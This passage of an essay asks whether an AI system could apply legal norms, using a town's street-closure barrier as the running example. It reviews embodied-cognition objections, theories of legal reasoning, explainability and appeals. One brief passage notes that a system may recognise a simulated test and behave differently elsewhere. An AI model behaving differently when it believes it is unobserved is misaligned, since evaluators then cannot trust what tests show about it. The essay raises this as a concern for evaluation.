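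Defenders of the embodied view doubt that anything without a living body could do this well. They make four claims that people often run together, although each threatens a different part of the task:

1. Concepts get their meaning from bodily experience. If so, a machine might misinterpret words such as "pain" and "emergency".
2. Evaluation needs feeling. If so, a machine might understand the plea but be unable to weigh it against the closure.
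3. Skilled judgement needs practical involvement in a world. If so, a machine could not tell which facts and norms are relevant.
4. Seeing what matters in a person's situation is a bodily, social skill. If so, a machine would misread the doctor and get the facts wrong.

A claim of this kind might show that no machine could do the task, that only a different kind of machine could, or that machines will make more mistakes in certain cases. The last conclusion needs much less evidence than the first.

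### Meaning and bodily experience

The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argue that people build abstract concepts from what their bodies have taught them. In *Embodied Cognition*, Johnson describes "image schemas", patterns such as balance, force, containment and movement along a path to a goal. Children meet these patterns when they stand up, push things or put toys in boxes, and later use them to think about things they cannot touch. People say that prices rise, for example, because a pile gets higher as they add to it. In an interview, Lakoff (1999) concluded that people can think "only what our embodied brains permit".

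Lakoff and Johnson think metaphors define almost all abstract moral concepts, including justice and rights, though they accept that people need no metaphor to understand that health is good. Legal language uses many such metaphors. For example, judges weigh reasons, exceptions override rules and drivers overstep limits. If Lakoff and Johnson are right, a machine with no bodily experience, such as lifting things or running out of breath, learns these words without part of their meaning.

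Evidence about how people acquire concepts does not show that there is no other way to acquire them, which weakens this argument. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, point out that people also learn concepts from language alone, for example from which words occur together. Most people who would understand the doctor's plea have never had a heart attack. *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them* explains that even researchers who think concepts need grounding, meaning a connection to something outside language, do not assume that only the body can provide it.

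Language models show some weakness where the embodied objection predicts it. Researchers have asked people and models to rate how strongly a word calls up sight, touch or movement. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* reports that models may struggle with such ratings, but that they improved substantially after further training on a sample of human answers. They improved without gaining a body, so data can make up at least part of the deficit. *Language writ large* suggests that constraints within human language, at a large enough scale, might explain why models seem to understand so much without any way to connect words to things. A barrier with a camera could connect some words to things.

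*Symbols and grounding in large language models* treats the wider debate as open and asks whether ungrounded models do measurably worse on the concepts where grounding should matter. That is also the useful question for the town. The town has some reason to expect a machine to make mistakes about physical matters, such as whether a breathless speaker is ill or has just been running, but no proof that a machine could never interpret the plea.

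### Feeling and evaluation

The neurologist Antonio Damasio argued in *Descartes' Error* (1994) that people need feelings to evaluate their options. This goes further than Haidt's claim that emotional reactions usually come first, because Damasio thinks people decide badly without them. His patient Elliot had lost part of his frontal lobes to a brain tumour and the surgery to remove it. Elliot still did well on intelligence tests and on questions about moral dilemmas. But he could spend an afternoon deciding how to sort some papers, and he lost his job and his savings, losses he described without distress. Damasio concluded that bodily reactions learned from experience, or "somatic markers", normally make some options feel bad before people start comparing them.

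Damasio's group tested the idea with a card game. Two decks paid large wins but lost money overall, while two others paid small wins and made money overall. Healthy players began to sweat before drawing from the bad decks and switched to the good ones, apparently before they could say why. Patients with damage like Elliot's did not sweat beforehand and kept drawing from the bad decks. But in 2004 Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned players more closely and found they usually knew which decks were better by the time they chose well. The sweating may therefore accompany knowledge rather than substitute for it. Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, cites other evidence that the body affects decisions, including studies in which the timing of the heartbeat influenced how people learned from rewards.

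If Damasio's claim also holds for machines, the system at the barrier might list every consideration, as Elliot could, and still choose badly. But Elliot's case shows what happens when a human brain loses a part it relies on. A machine built differently may not need that part, just as an electric car doesn't need a petrol engine. The utilitarian calculation for the street used a value of £5 million for the patient's life. Comparing that with the risk to pedestrians required no feeling, although people had to choose the figure.

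A machine might also have something that does the work of a feeling. Candia-Rivera proposes machines modelled on interoception, the body's sensing of its own internal state. Such a machine would have to meet four measurable requirements:

- It keeps estimates of its own state, such as its energy, load or uncertainty.
- It holds these within set ranges when conditions change.
- It adjusts how it learns, explores or decides as its uncertainty changes.
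- It changes its subgoals when its internal state drifts.

One version uses reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns to maximise a reward:

r = r_task − λ × c

Here r_task is the reward for doing the task, c is the penalty for letting internal variables leave their ranges, and λ is the weight given to that penalty. Candia-Rivera does not suggest that such a machine would feel anything.

This could help at the barrier. If the doctor's plea pushed the system's uncertainty out of range, the system could ask for the house number or call a human warden. Its response would depend largely on its settings. Candia-Rivera describes a conservative kind of regulation, in which a machine under strain sticks to the options it already rates highly, and a searching kind, in which it tries others. A system using the conservative kind might keep the barrier down.

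But the cost term makes the machine's decisions depend on its own condition, whereas the duty to help concerns someone else's. With a high λ, an overheating barrier might keep the doctor out to protect its motor. People's bodies react to other people's distress as well as their own, and monitoring energy and load does not reproduce that, so the designers would still have to put the patient's welfare into r_task. Damasio's claim may justify building a different kind of machine, but this design would improve the machine's hesitation more than its response to the patient's needs.

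### Knowing what is relevant

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, author of *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), argued that skilled judgement depends on taking part in practical activities. Learner drivers, for example, change gear at the speeds their instructor gives them, while experienced drivers change when the engine sounds and feels right, without consulting a rule. He thought that rules mainly help beginners, and that experts who try to state their rules fall back on the ones they learned as beginners.

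The argument casts doubt on whether a machine can find the relevant facts and norms. When the doctor's car stops at the barrier, it is raining, the radio is on, a dog is barking on the back seat and a medical bag lies open beside it. A program with rules about which facts matter would need further rules for applying those rules, which leads to the regress that Wittgenstein found in rule-following. Dreyfus thought people avoid the regress because they are already engaged in doing something. Someone trying to get help to a patient notices the bag rather than the dog. The rule-based programs of the 1970s and 1980s largely supported Dreyfus's view, because their designers never managed to write down everyday common sense.

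Language models are a better test, since nobody gives them a list of what is relevant. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) asked six models and members of the public what mattered morally in short stories, then had nearly 1,200 raters compare the answers in pairs. On 12 published stories, every model's answers did at least as well as the public's best. On 12 new stories that mixed the important details with irrelevant ones, three of the models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did worse than the public at identifying what mattered, and the other three did about as well. Professional philosophers did no better than the public.

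Those models are now several generations old. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, tested eight newer models on 1,000 cases. They added distractions, such as an emotional story or an unrelated chat, and measured how much the meaning of each model's list of morally relevant features changed. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, average similarity ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated cases. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not what the list was about. The scores show consistency rather than correctness, and the researchers acknowledge that a model producing generic lists would also look stable.

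These results count against the strongest version of Dreyfus's claim. Systems without bodies or practical lives can often pick out what matters in a written description, probably because they learned from the writing of people who do have practical lives. But in both studies someone had already turned the situation into text. Nobody has done this at the barrier, so the system has to notice the open bag itself. Dreyfus's argument shows that the town needs a different kind of machine from the street program. If that machine learns, the argument is mainly a reason to expect mistakes in live scenes.

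### Reading the person at the barrier

A warden who hears the strain in the doctor's voice sees someone hurrying to help, without first recording a pitch and a facial expression and then inferring what they mean. Van Grunsven calls this moral perception, which means seeing other people as beings who have inner lives and matter, and responding to them as such. A parent who sees a child shiver and wraps it in a blanket does the same.

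On the enactivist account, living creatures must keep themselves alive, so they perceive their surroundings in terms of what they can do there. A hungry animal sees an apple as something to grab and eat. People also learn from their community to see what others need, for example that someone absorbed in a book wants to be left alone. Van Grunsven concludes that machines cannot perceive people this way, partly because nobody can affect a machine as one person affects another.

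People often misread each other too. They have long dismissed autistic people's gestures and expressions as meaningless or pathological, and van Grunsven sees similar failures in how people perceive women and disabled, older, Black and trans people. Suppose the doctor is autistic and asks to be let through in a flat voice, looking at the dashboard. A warden might think the doctor is lying. But people can learn to see others better, as when a non-autistic parent gradually learns to read an autistic child. Van Grunsven, following the philosopher Iris Murdoch, counts this as moral progress.

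Van Grunsven thinks modern law tries to encourage such progress. The rule of law developed partly as people came to see state torture as a violation of someone with moral standing. Laws such as the Americans with Disabilities Act bring disabled people into workplaces where others can get to know them. Judges meet defendants face to face in court, which can make a judge reconsider a general category that fits the defendant badly.

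Van Grunsven argues that AI adjudication could weaken all this by replacing meetings with data. Judges would get less practice at reading people and might spend their training learning about software instead. Legislators might avoid words that are hard to quantify. People whom the law overlooks might stop trying to change it, because a system trained on past rulings tends to repeat them, while human judges change their minds and eventually retire. The EU's AI Act reserves final judicial decisions for humans, but van Grunsven doubts that this is enough, since people tend to defer to machines.

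Most of these harms do not depend on enactivism. Judges who stopped meeting defendants would lose practice even if the machine read people perfectly. The argument is therefore stronger as a warning about what might happen to courts than as proof of what machines cannot do. It also needs a comparison with human courts, whose record is poor in places. Van Grunsven reports that employers won 92% of the cases in the ten years after the disabilities act took effect. The paper tentatively suggests using AI to challenge judges by pointing out possible bias in their decisions.

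The enactivist claim predicts that a system at the barrier will misjudge people with an unusual manner. One trained mostly on typical speakers would probably misjudge the autistic doctor, and would repeat the mistake at every barrier in town. But such mistakes are easier to fix in a system than in a warden. The system's designers could play it the same plea in many voices and correct its judgments, or stop it from treating a person's manner as evidence.

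### A shared form of life

Some of what a warden knows comes from living in the same world as the driver. Hildebrandt's (2021) lecture on artificial legal intelligence, *The Nature of Rules Inferred by Way of ALI*, builds on Wittgenstein's idea of a form of life, the shared activities that give words their use. Judges rely on unspoken knowledge of a world they share with the people they judge. They have paid bills, run late and worried about sick relatives. A machine has done none of this. It works from the traces people leave in data, and even what engineers call its experience consists of data or code.

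Hildebrandt, in *The Artificial Intelligence of European Union Law*, argues that people can take three points of view. They have a first-person view of their own lives, a second-person view when they anticipate how another person will understand them, and a third-person view when they describe a situation from outside. When the doctor says "please", the warden is the person addressed and knows that the doctor expects an answer. In Hildebrandt's account, a machine only fits mathematical functions to data, a method that builds on people's ability to take the third-person view. People also create institutions by what they say, as when an official marries a couple by declaring them married. Hildebrandt concludes that machines can simulate this kind of intelligence but cannot institute it.

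The point about instituting seems to concern authority more than ability, and a legislature could give a machine's output authority, as Solum noted of DissoMaster. Hildebrandt's lecture comes close to this view, since it traces the legal effects of code partly to the people who develop, provide and deploy it.

The point about a shared world is harder to answer, because practices change before anyone writes about them. Suppose volunteers in the town start answering emergency calls in their own cars and put a green card on the dashboard. A warden who lives there would soon hear about the cards from neighbours. The system would learn about them only after someone recorded the practice, and until then it would turn volunteers away. Regular updates would shorten the delay. Human judges also share less with some defendants than the argument implies, since a wealthy judge may never have had to choose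 between paying a fine and buying food.

In the lecture, Hildebrandt argues that legal judgement is not computable, but that people can make it computable in different ways, with different consequences. She does not rule out automating legal decisions. To make "urgent" computable, the barrier's designers might use the speaker's tone, a medical licence or the distance to the nearest ambulance. Requiring a licence would exclude the neighbour with the defibrillator. Hildebrandt argues that adding a human to the process will not solve this, because the important choices come earlier, in the design. This point holds even if a machine could share a form of life.

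### Hanna's case against a mechanical Kant

Hanna makes the most sweeping argument for impossibility in *On the Impossibility of Kantbots*, a paper for a 2025 Kant conference in Brazil. A Kantbot would be a conscious, intelligent digital system that equalled or exceeded all of Kant's achievements in science and philosophy. Hanna thinks consciousness and intelligence belong to whole living animals in their surroundings, so looking for them in a brain alone would be like looking for a university in its administration building.

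Hanna gives ten reasons why a Kantbot is impossible:

- Only animals can be conscious, and only conscious animals can have human intelligence (two arguments).
- Computers cannot read some meaningless texts that Kant could read, or tell some left-handed objects from their right-handed counterparts (two arguments).
- Kant could carry out operations over vague or uncountable domains, and go beyond the limits that the logician Kurt Gödel proved for formal systems, but computers cannot (two arguments).
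- Computers cannot turn false or morally bad material into something true or good, have or simulate human feelings, pretend to be computers (since nothing can pretend to be what it already is), or supply the background of meaning that they depend on (four arguments).

In the arguments about animals, Hanna assumes without proof that only animals can be conscious, which anyone who thinks a machine might be conscious will deny. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system of the relevant kind leaves some truths of arithmetic unproved. Hanna's argument from this result also requires evidence that people don't share this limit, and nobody has shown that a person could prove all those truths. Hanna also holds that no machine's operations can ever equal or exceed the achievements of intelligent humans, but chess programs disproved this in the 1990s.

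The barrier does not have to produce original philosophy, and even if Kantbots were impossible, Sanwoolu's argument that a machine can apply Kant's test without being a free agent would still stand. The arguments about vagueness and background matter most for the barrier. Language models already work with vague words like "emergency", so what matters is how often they misapply them. The system would depend on the town for its background of laws and customs, as a newly hired warden does.

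### Whether the machine must care about the norm

The town might reply that it needs correct decisions and does not care how the system reaches them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that apt answers to moral questions do not show the understanding or concern that normally supports moral judgement. Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026), in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, call this the facsimile problem, because a model may imitate reasoning without understanding. For the town, the difference matters only if it leads to wrong decisions in unusual cases, so there is good reason to test the system on the case of the neighbour with the defibrillator.

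Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, go further and argue that even a machine without conscious experience could in principle be committed to a norm. They start from the political philosopher John Rawls's view that, in questions of justice, a person must have a sense of justice and a conception of their own good. A sense of justice includes the ability to understand principles of justice, apply them and act because of them, not merely in line with them.

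Understanding and applying principles are cognitive skills, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar see no reason why these should require experience. Acting from a principle seems to depend more on inner motive, but they answer that Rawls wanted to rule out people who cooperate only while it suits them, so the requirement is a commitment that survives a change of circumstances. Training or built-in monitoring might give a machine such a commitment. Researchers could test for it by, for example, placing the machine in the majority in one simulated vote and in the minority in another, and they could also examine its internal workings. However, a system may recognise the simulated test and behave differently elsewhere.

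Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think that leading models already show considerable normative competence but that no current system has a full sense of justice. They also doubt that future systems will develop one unless someone designs them to.

Their argument applies to only part of the embodied view. Rawls deliberately kept disputed theories of mind out of his definition of a person, so the argument limits what a follower of Rawls may demand of a citizen but does not settle whether Damasio or Hanna is right about minds. It also concerns conscious experience, whereas Hildebrandt and van Grunsven appeal to taking part in social life as well. It is still a challenge to anyone who says that a machine could only ever imitate commitment, because they would have to explain what was missing from a barrier that treated the doctor's plea the same way at 3 a.m., with nobody checking its decisions, as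 it did during an inspection.

### Giving the machine a body

If bodies matter, designers could try giving the machine one. Cruz (2019), in *Shared Moral Foundations of Embodied Artificial Intelligence*, argues that any AI with the full range of human intelligence would need a body, and would then share the foundations of human morality. Cruz draws on research that treats thought as dependent on the body and its surroundings. For instance, the nerve cells that drive a leech's swimming do not fire fast enough without normal feedback from the water. Cruz admits that some popular experiments in the field failed to replicate, including one in which people had seemed to find cartoons funnier when they held a pen between their teeth, which forced a smile.

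An embodied machine would live among others who wanted the same limited resources. It would achieve more by cooperating with them and would depend on shared tools and customs. Cruz thinks human morality grew out of these conditions and expects embodied machines to differ in their values no more than people do. An AI with wildly alien goals would not seem intelligent to us, according to Cruz, but a town could still put one in charge of a barrier.

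The shared conditions explain why a machine would have to deal with other people, but not how it would treat them. Cruz's own list of ways to settle a conflict over resources includes deception and open conflict. A robot warden that moved around the street might judge distances and dangers better than a fixed camera, but it would never have been short of breath or afraid of dying. Some human wardens would still keep the barrier down, even though they share all of Cruz's foundations.

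## Giving reasons and answering challenges

If a regulatory AI system handled the closed street for ten years, and every decision matched what a careful, well-informed judge would have decided, a critic could still doubt that the system had applied the norm on the sign. A pupil can likewise get full marks without doing any arithmetic, by copying every answer from a clever neighbour.

### Predicting, justifying and deciding

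Suppose the town has fined the doctor's driver, who appeals. A local reporter who has watched the appeals panel for years predicts that it will cancel the fine. The driver's solicitor justifies cancelling it by arguing that the law of necessity covers rushing to a dying patient. The panel, which has the authority to cancel the fine, then cancels it.

A correct prediction, a good argument and a binding decision do not guarantee one another. The reporter may predict the outcome correctly only because the panel is lenient on Fridays. The solicitor may have the better argument and still lose. The panel may cancel the fine for a bad reason, and the driver then owes nothing unless a court overturns the ruling. A test that counts how often a machine's decisions match the panel's measures how well the machine predicts, as the reporter does.

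In 1897 the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. defined law as nothing more than "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". Davis accepts that prediction is enough for some purposes, such as estimating what a lawsuit might cost a company. But a lawyer cannot tell a client that murder is legal if it leaves no evidence, even if an acquittal is certain. Likewise, a driver who knows that the camera on a restricted street is off on Sundays can predict that there will be no fine, but is still not allowed to enter. Hart added that judges cannot decide cases by predicting their own decisions.

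### Davis on moral judgement and theories of law

Davis notes that a machine partly escapes Hart's objection because it would be predicting other people's moral judgements. But moral judgements depend on their setting, so the machine would need many human rulings on closely similar cases. If machines replaced the judges, there would be no new human rulings, and the old ones would fit new cases less and less well. Rulings also mix moral reasons with prudence, habit and bias, and a machine could not separate the moral reasons from the rest without making a moral judgement itself. Choosing the most common interpretation would not help if judges tended to share a mistake.

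How much this matters depends on what law is. Legal positivists hold that social facts, such as what a council enacted, ultimately determine the law. Natural lawyers hold that finding out what the law is sometimes takes moral judgement as well. If machines could describe and predict but not judge morally, each theory would leave people a different share of the work:

| Theory of law | Place of morality in saying what the law is | Work left for people |
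|---|---|---|
| Exclusive positivism | None | Making new law, and perhaps some decisions in applying it |
| Inclusive positivism | Only where the law itself brings morality in, as a statute might with the word "fair" | Answering those moral questions |
| Natural law | Sometimes unavoidable | A large part of interpretation |

Davis proposes "Legal Dualism", the view that the right theory of law depends on why someone is interpreting the law. Positivism suits a person who wants to describe the law or predict a ruling. A judge looks to the law for moral guidance, often finds that it allows several interpretations, and has to choose one. Following Dworkin, Davis suggests that the judge should weigh how well each interpretation fits the existing law and how well it justifies that law morally. Machines may soon assess fit better than people do. In the street case, however, both readings of "emergency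 vehicle" fit the sign, so fit alone cannot determine which to choose.

The premise that machines cannot make moral judgements rests largely on the claim that they must get their ultimate aims from people. Davis imagines a self-driving car that can either almost certainly kill a drunk driver who has veered into its path or almost certainly kill a child crossing the road. The first option gives the driver a 5% chance of surviving and the child 55%, an average of 0.6 lives saved. The second gives the driver a 95% chance and the child 5%, an average of 1.0. A car given the aim of saving the most lives would therefore choose the option likely to kill the child, and someone has to decide whether the driver's guilt should change that.

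This premise is outdated. Davis wrote in 2018 that AI had not learned to make arguments that would persuade a moral philosopher. Language models now routinely write moral arguments, and a current model would very probably bring up the driver's guilt without being asked. Davis could reply that the model is still only predicting what people would say, but that would change the objection from what machines can do to how they do it.

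### The syntax monster

Ebrahimi Afrouzi builds an argument on that point by imagining two creatures that replace human judges. Both correctly predict every word a judge would have written. The first, a Martian, tracks every particle in the universe to predict which ink marks the judge would have put on the page. The second, a "syntax monster", uses statistical patterns in all existing texts.

Each creature orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why he ought to pay. If they answered truthfully, the Martian would describe particles and the monster would describe patterns of characters. Neither is the right kind of answer to Tom's question, and Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks Tom could fairly walk away with a chuckle. The printed judgment does contain reasons, because it copies what the human judge would have written, but the decision was not based on them.

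The same monster could replace an economist, whose market forecasts rest on correlations anyway, but not a judge, because people expect a judge's decision to rest on a norm. This standard is low enough that a judge who mechanically applies a pointless rule meets it, and so does a tyrant acting on a whim. Traffic lights do not have to meet it, because the demand to stop comes from the law, which only refers to the light.

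The legal scholar Eugene Volokh has argued that persuasive written reasons are enough, whatever process produced the decision. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that many cases have no single right outcome in advance. In such cases, an outcome is right partly because it came from a process people can defend, and a decision based on reasons is easier to defend than one based on correlation. Juries are a harder problem because they give no reasons. Ebrahimi Afrouzi suggests that juries settle facts, or that each juror has private reasons, but concedes that the argument may have to exclude jury trials.

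The claim that AI systems only ever predict what people would do is more doubtful. It fits Ebrahimi Afrouzi's example of a tool that flags hate speech by predicting what a human moderator would flag. Aparna Balagopalan and colleagues found that people are more likely to say that a post contains hate speech than that it breaks a rule against hate speech. A tool trained on people's answers about whether posts contain hate speech is therefore too strict. Wardens might similarly agree that the doctor's car was a private vehicle in a closed street but deny that it had broken the rule.

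The claim applies less well to a language model that first writes out the rule, the facts and the possible exceptions, then decides from what it has written. If removing the defence of necessity from its materials changes its decision, but changing the driver's name does not, the defence plays part of the role it plays in a judge's decision. Ebrahimi Afrouzi would say that each step is still a correlation. But he rejects the parallel argument about people because, he argues, reasoning emerges from brain processes without being reducible to them. He needs to show that reasoning could not also emerge from statistical processes, but he mostly assumes this.

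The low standard also has an odd result. The street program derived its fine from written rules, so its decision rested on a norm even though it fined the doctor's driver. A system that learned from past decisions and excused the driver would fail the test.

### Whether a machine's reasons can persuade

The philosopher Chaïm Perelman held that legal arguments address an ideal audience whom only rational argument could persuade. On a common view of judging, the need to give such arguments constrains the decision as well as the written opinion. Judges must not choose an outcome they cannot justify in legal terms, so whoever decides the case must also be the one who justifies it.

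AI judges face two objections about giving reasons. The first is that explaining a machine's output is different from justifying it. A list of the factors that most influenced a score may help an engineer, but it is not an argument that a driver ought to pay. The second concerns cases in which the law leaves judges a choice. A human judge has to turn a personal view into a legal argument that others can examine, but a system trained on past rulings may treat the differences between judges as noise and give the most likely answer.

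Both objections are strong against a system that only produces scores, but a language model can argue. Its designers can make it write its argument before deciding and reject any outcome it cannot support. The quality of an argument doesn't depend on who wrote it. If the defence of necessity covers the doctor's driver, a machine's explanation of why should persuade a fair-minded reader as much as a solicitor's would.

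A judge also has to apply the same reasons in later cases. A judge who excuses the doctor on Monday because a life was in danger has to excuse the neighbour with the defibrillator on Tuesday, or explain the difference. A model that writes each opinion afresh may not follow the reasons it gave earlier. The town could reduce this problem by giving the system's past decisions back to it as precedents and checking that it follows them.

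### Are human judges black boxes too?

*The black box problem revisited* (Brożek, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defends machines against the objection that their decisions can't be explained. It imagines a program that helps judges sentence repeat offenders by searching more past cases than anyone could read in a lifetime. Nobody can tell which pattern led the program to a particular sentence, but the same is true of a judge, because research, including Haidt's, suggests that people make most decisions unconsciously. Engineers know how the program looks for patterns, whereas psychologists have only a rough outline of how the mind does it.

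They divide the worry about black boxes into four problems:

- Opacity: people cannot see how the system reached its decision. The team does not consider this a genuine problem, since human minds are more opaque.
- Strangeness: people understand each other in terms of beliefs and desires, and find it hard to see a program as making a decision at all. The team expects this to last.
- Unpredictability: people dislike surprising results, but they use machine learning partly to find what they would have missed.
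- Justification: people expect reasons for a decision. The team thinks a system can meet this expectation if people accept reasons that come after the decision.

Brożek and colleagues propose a system with two modules to supply such reasons. An intuitive module learns from past cases and suggests a decision. A rational module then works backwards from that decision, using a logic of defeasible rules, to look for a justification. If it finds none, it can veto the decision or send it back for changes.

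In the street case, the intuitive module might suggest admitting the doctor, and the rational module would find a justification in the defence of necessity. If the intuitive module had learned to favour the council leader's friends, the rational module would find no rule to support admitting them and would veto the suggestion. But the ambulance on a social call would get through, because the exemption for emergency vehicles seems to justify admitting it.

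The veto also gives little protection when the law supports either answer. If the town had never settled what "emergency vehicle" meant, the rational module could justify fining one doctor and excusing another. An intuitive module biased against drivers with foreign accents could then determine which doctor was fined. Each set of reasons would look sound on its own, and only a comparison of many decisions would reveal the bias.

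Ebrahimi Afrouzi answers the comparison with human minds by arguing that if human judges also lacked genuine reasons, that would discredit courts without making machines any more suitable. This is a fair reply to anyone who claims that machines meet the ideal. It helps less when a town has to choose between a machine and a traffic warden, because the town needs to know which falls further short of it.

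### Solum's comparison with human agencies

Solum judges every objection by that comparison, requiring the machine to do only as well as the agency it would replace. Solum applies this test to systems that both write and apply laws, so a system that only applies the town's sign should pass it more easily.

One objection to an AI regulator is that nobody elected it. But legislatures already delegate power to independent regulators whom voters cannot remove, and if a statute is enough to make those regulators legitimate, it should be enough for a machine. American law requires Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide it, and Congress could also give one to an AI system. Solum expects people to accept an AI regulator for traffic but to fight one for climate policy, prisons or terrorism, where the rules create losers and raise moral disagreements.

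Solum separates the transparency of norms from the transparency of the process that produces them. If the norms existed only inside a neural network, they would amount to secret law, which the rule of law forbids. A hidden process for writing public norms is less serious, since legislators also make deals in private. In the street case, the system would be applying secret law if it had learned to excuse cars with medical bags on the seat and the town had never published that exception.

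Solum also considers equity, in Aristotle's sense of correcting a general rule when it would be unfair in a particular case. A program with fixed rules cannot do this, but a system that learns might. Solum adds that human regulators may not be very good at it. Excusing the doctor's driver is an act of equity, so the town could compare the system with its wardens on such cases.

The test is useful because critics must name the function that a machine would perform worse. One such function is answering for decisions. Councillors can question the head of the traffic department, and voters can remove the councillors. Only people can answer in this way, so a fair comparison should cover the machine together with the officials responsible for it. But a machine as secretive as a bad agency would pass the test if that agency were the benchmark. Solum recognises this and says that the agencies may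 need reform too.

### Keeping the law open to argument

Chesterman, Bennett Moses and Pagallo, in *All Rise for the Honourable Robot Judge?*, describe courts that have already automated some of their work. At the Hangzhou Internet Court, an animated judge with a synthetic voice has asked the parties questions before trial. Software in Chinese courts also shows judges similar cases and issues an "abnormal judgment warning" if a proposed decision departs too far from past ones.

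Chesterman and colleagues warn that using such forecasts throughout a legal system would replace making decisions with predicting them. A rational answer is enough for some legal questions, but for others it may matter more how and why someone reached the answer, and whom the public can hold to account. On this view, law has to remain open to political argument.

Warnings about abnormal judgments might discourage valuable changes in the law, such as the one made in *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the case of the snail in the ginger beer. A system trained on the earlier cases would probably have predicted that Mrs Donoghue would lose, and a warning might have discouraged the judges who ruled in her favour. A panel that wanted to be the first to excuse a doctor's driver would get the same warning. But human precedent also discourages change, and a warning that made judges explain a departure might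 improve their reasons. The danger is greatest where judges fear the consequences of ignoring the warning, or where the system has replaced the human judges who could ignore it.

Günther criticises the hope behind such systems that technology could remove the imperfections of law. He describes two ideals. One is a perfect norm, which would tell each person exactly what to do in every situation, as a microdirective would. The other is perfect compliance, where nobody could do anything else. He thinks both are false and gives two warnings.

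One warning concerns power. If every driver received a personal command, the state would know everyone's commands, but each driver would know only their own. Drivers would find it hard to object together because they could not put themselves in each other's place or tell whether the system treated them alike. The other warning concerns judgement. Citizens are supposed to both make the law and be bound by it, and to give and demand reasons in both roles. If machines made every choice about compliance, people might lose the ability to judge what a norm requires and to criticise it.

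Suppose a module in the doctor's car prevented it from entering the closed street. There would be no fine to contest, and the town might never learn that its rule had a gap. A fine lets the driver act first and give reasons later. These are good reasons to prefer fines to barriers wherever exceptions are likely and the street is not especially dangerous.

The claim about lost judgement is more speculative, because Günther doesn't measure the loss. He also calls the use of microdirectives a question of degree, and finds it hard to object to a device that stops a drunk driver from starting a car. If machines took over only such clear cases, people would presumably still practise moral judgement often.

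### Reasons and an appeal for the doctor's driver

A notice that said only "Vehicle not authorised, confidence 94%" would give the doctor's driver nothing to answer. The driver needs to know which facts and which interpretation led to the fine. A usable statement could be as short as this:

1. The camera recorded the car entering at 2:06 p.m., and the vehicle register lists it as private.
2. The driver said that the passenger was a doctor on the way to a heart attack. The system did not accept this because it found no emergency call on record.
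3. The town's order exempts "emergency vehicles". The system takes this to mean vehicles registered as ambulances, fire engines or police cars, and not any vehicle on its way to an emergency.
4. A defence of necessity would apply if the driver reasonably believed that a life was in danger and no open road was fast enough.
5. The surgery's telephone log would probably lead the system to cancel the fine.
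6. The driver can appeal free of charge to a named official and need not pay until the appeal is over.

Brożek and colleagues list four principles for explainable AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The system should give evidence for its output, explain it in terms its users can understand, describe accurately how it reached that output, and work only within the limits of its knowledge. The accuracy of the description is the hardest to check, because a fluent explanation can be false. But the fifth line can be tested. If the town adds the telephone log and the system still imposes the fine, the explanation was wrong.

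The right kind of appeal depends on what the driver disputes:

| Objection | Example | Who should decide | Result if the driver wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| The facts are wrong | The surgery's log shows the call | The system, then a person if the facts are still in dispute | The town cancels the fine |
| The system misread the rule | "Emergency vehicle" should cover any car going to an emergency | A person who can decide the case afresh | The town cancels the fine and corrects the system |
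| The rule is bad | The closure delays help to people at the far end | The council, or a court if the council exceeded its powers | The council changes the order, or the court strikes it down |

If a driver wins on the second ground, the town should search its records and refund everyone it fined under the same interpretation. This would be much harder if thirty wardens had each interpreted the sign differently.

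Ebrahimi Afrouzi doubts that appeals can make an AI judge acceptable, arguing that everyone who loses would appeal because the decision lacked a genuine reason. A person would then have to decide each case again, which would make the machine redundant. Tired or busy reviewers might also just approve what the machine wrote. This second worry is realistic, though the town could have the reviewer read the driver's case and reach a provisional view before seeing the system's reasons.

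The first seems exaggerated for small fines. Most drivers who took a short cut to work know that a person would fine them too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the town issues 5,000 fines a year and a fresh review takes 15 minutes. Reviewing them all would take 1,250 hours, less than one full-time job. If one driver in ten appealed, the reviews would take 125 hours. Software can also make appealing easier. Chesterman and colleagues mention DoNotPay, a chatbot that a seventeen-year-old student wrote to help people contest parking fines.

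If its interpretations were published, the system would no longer be applying secret law. At least for drivers who appeal, a human reviewer would make the moral judgement that Davis thinks machines cannot make. The table's last row keeps the rule open to argument, as Chesterman and colleagues want, but only if councillors actually reconsider the closure when appeals reveal a problem. None of this would show that the system's original decision rested on a reason in Ebrahimi Afrouzi's sense, and most drivers would receive only that decision.

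The council could try to avoid that last difficulty by giving the system the same legal position as traffic lights. It could pass a law under which the owner of any car the system identifies in the street owes a fixed sum unless a person cancels it on appeal. The demand would then come from the law, and the system's identification of the car would only be a condition for it. This works well for the late commuter, whose car the system only has to identify. For the doctor's driver, the system would also be deciding what "emergency vehicle" means, which traffic lights don't do.

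## Testing whether a system applies norms well

Before a town lets a system decide what "emergency vehicle" means, it needs evidence of how the system makes such decisions. Some of the best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers gave language models cases that human judges had already decided. The researchers varied a few features of each case, which showed what the decisions depended on.

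### A car accident, 61 judges and GPT-5

Klerman and Spamann, who published their results in 2024, asked 61 US federal judges to decide the case of the two friends and the car accident. Each judge took over from an imaginary colleague who had fallen ill. They had 50 minutes to choose between Kansas law, with its cap on damages, and Nebraska law, which had none. Three features varied:

- The court sat either in Wyoming, which has a rule, or in South Dakota, which has a standard.
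- The accident happened in Kansas and both friends lived in Nebraska, or the other way round.
- Either the injured friend or the driver was the more sympathetic person. A party might be a paramedic in one version and a drug dealer in another.

This 2 × 2 × 2 design gives eight versions of the case. If judges follow the law, the first two features alone determine the result.

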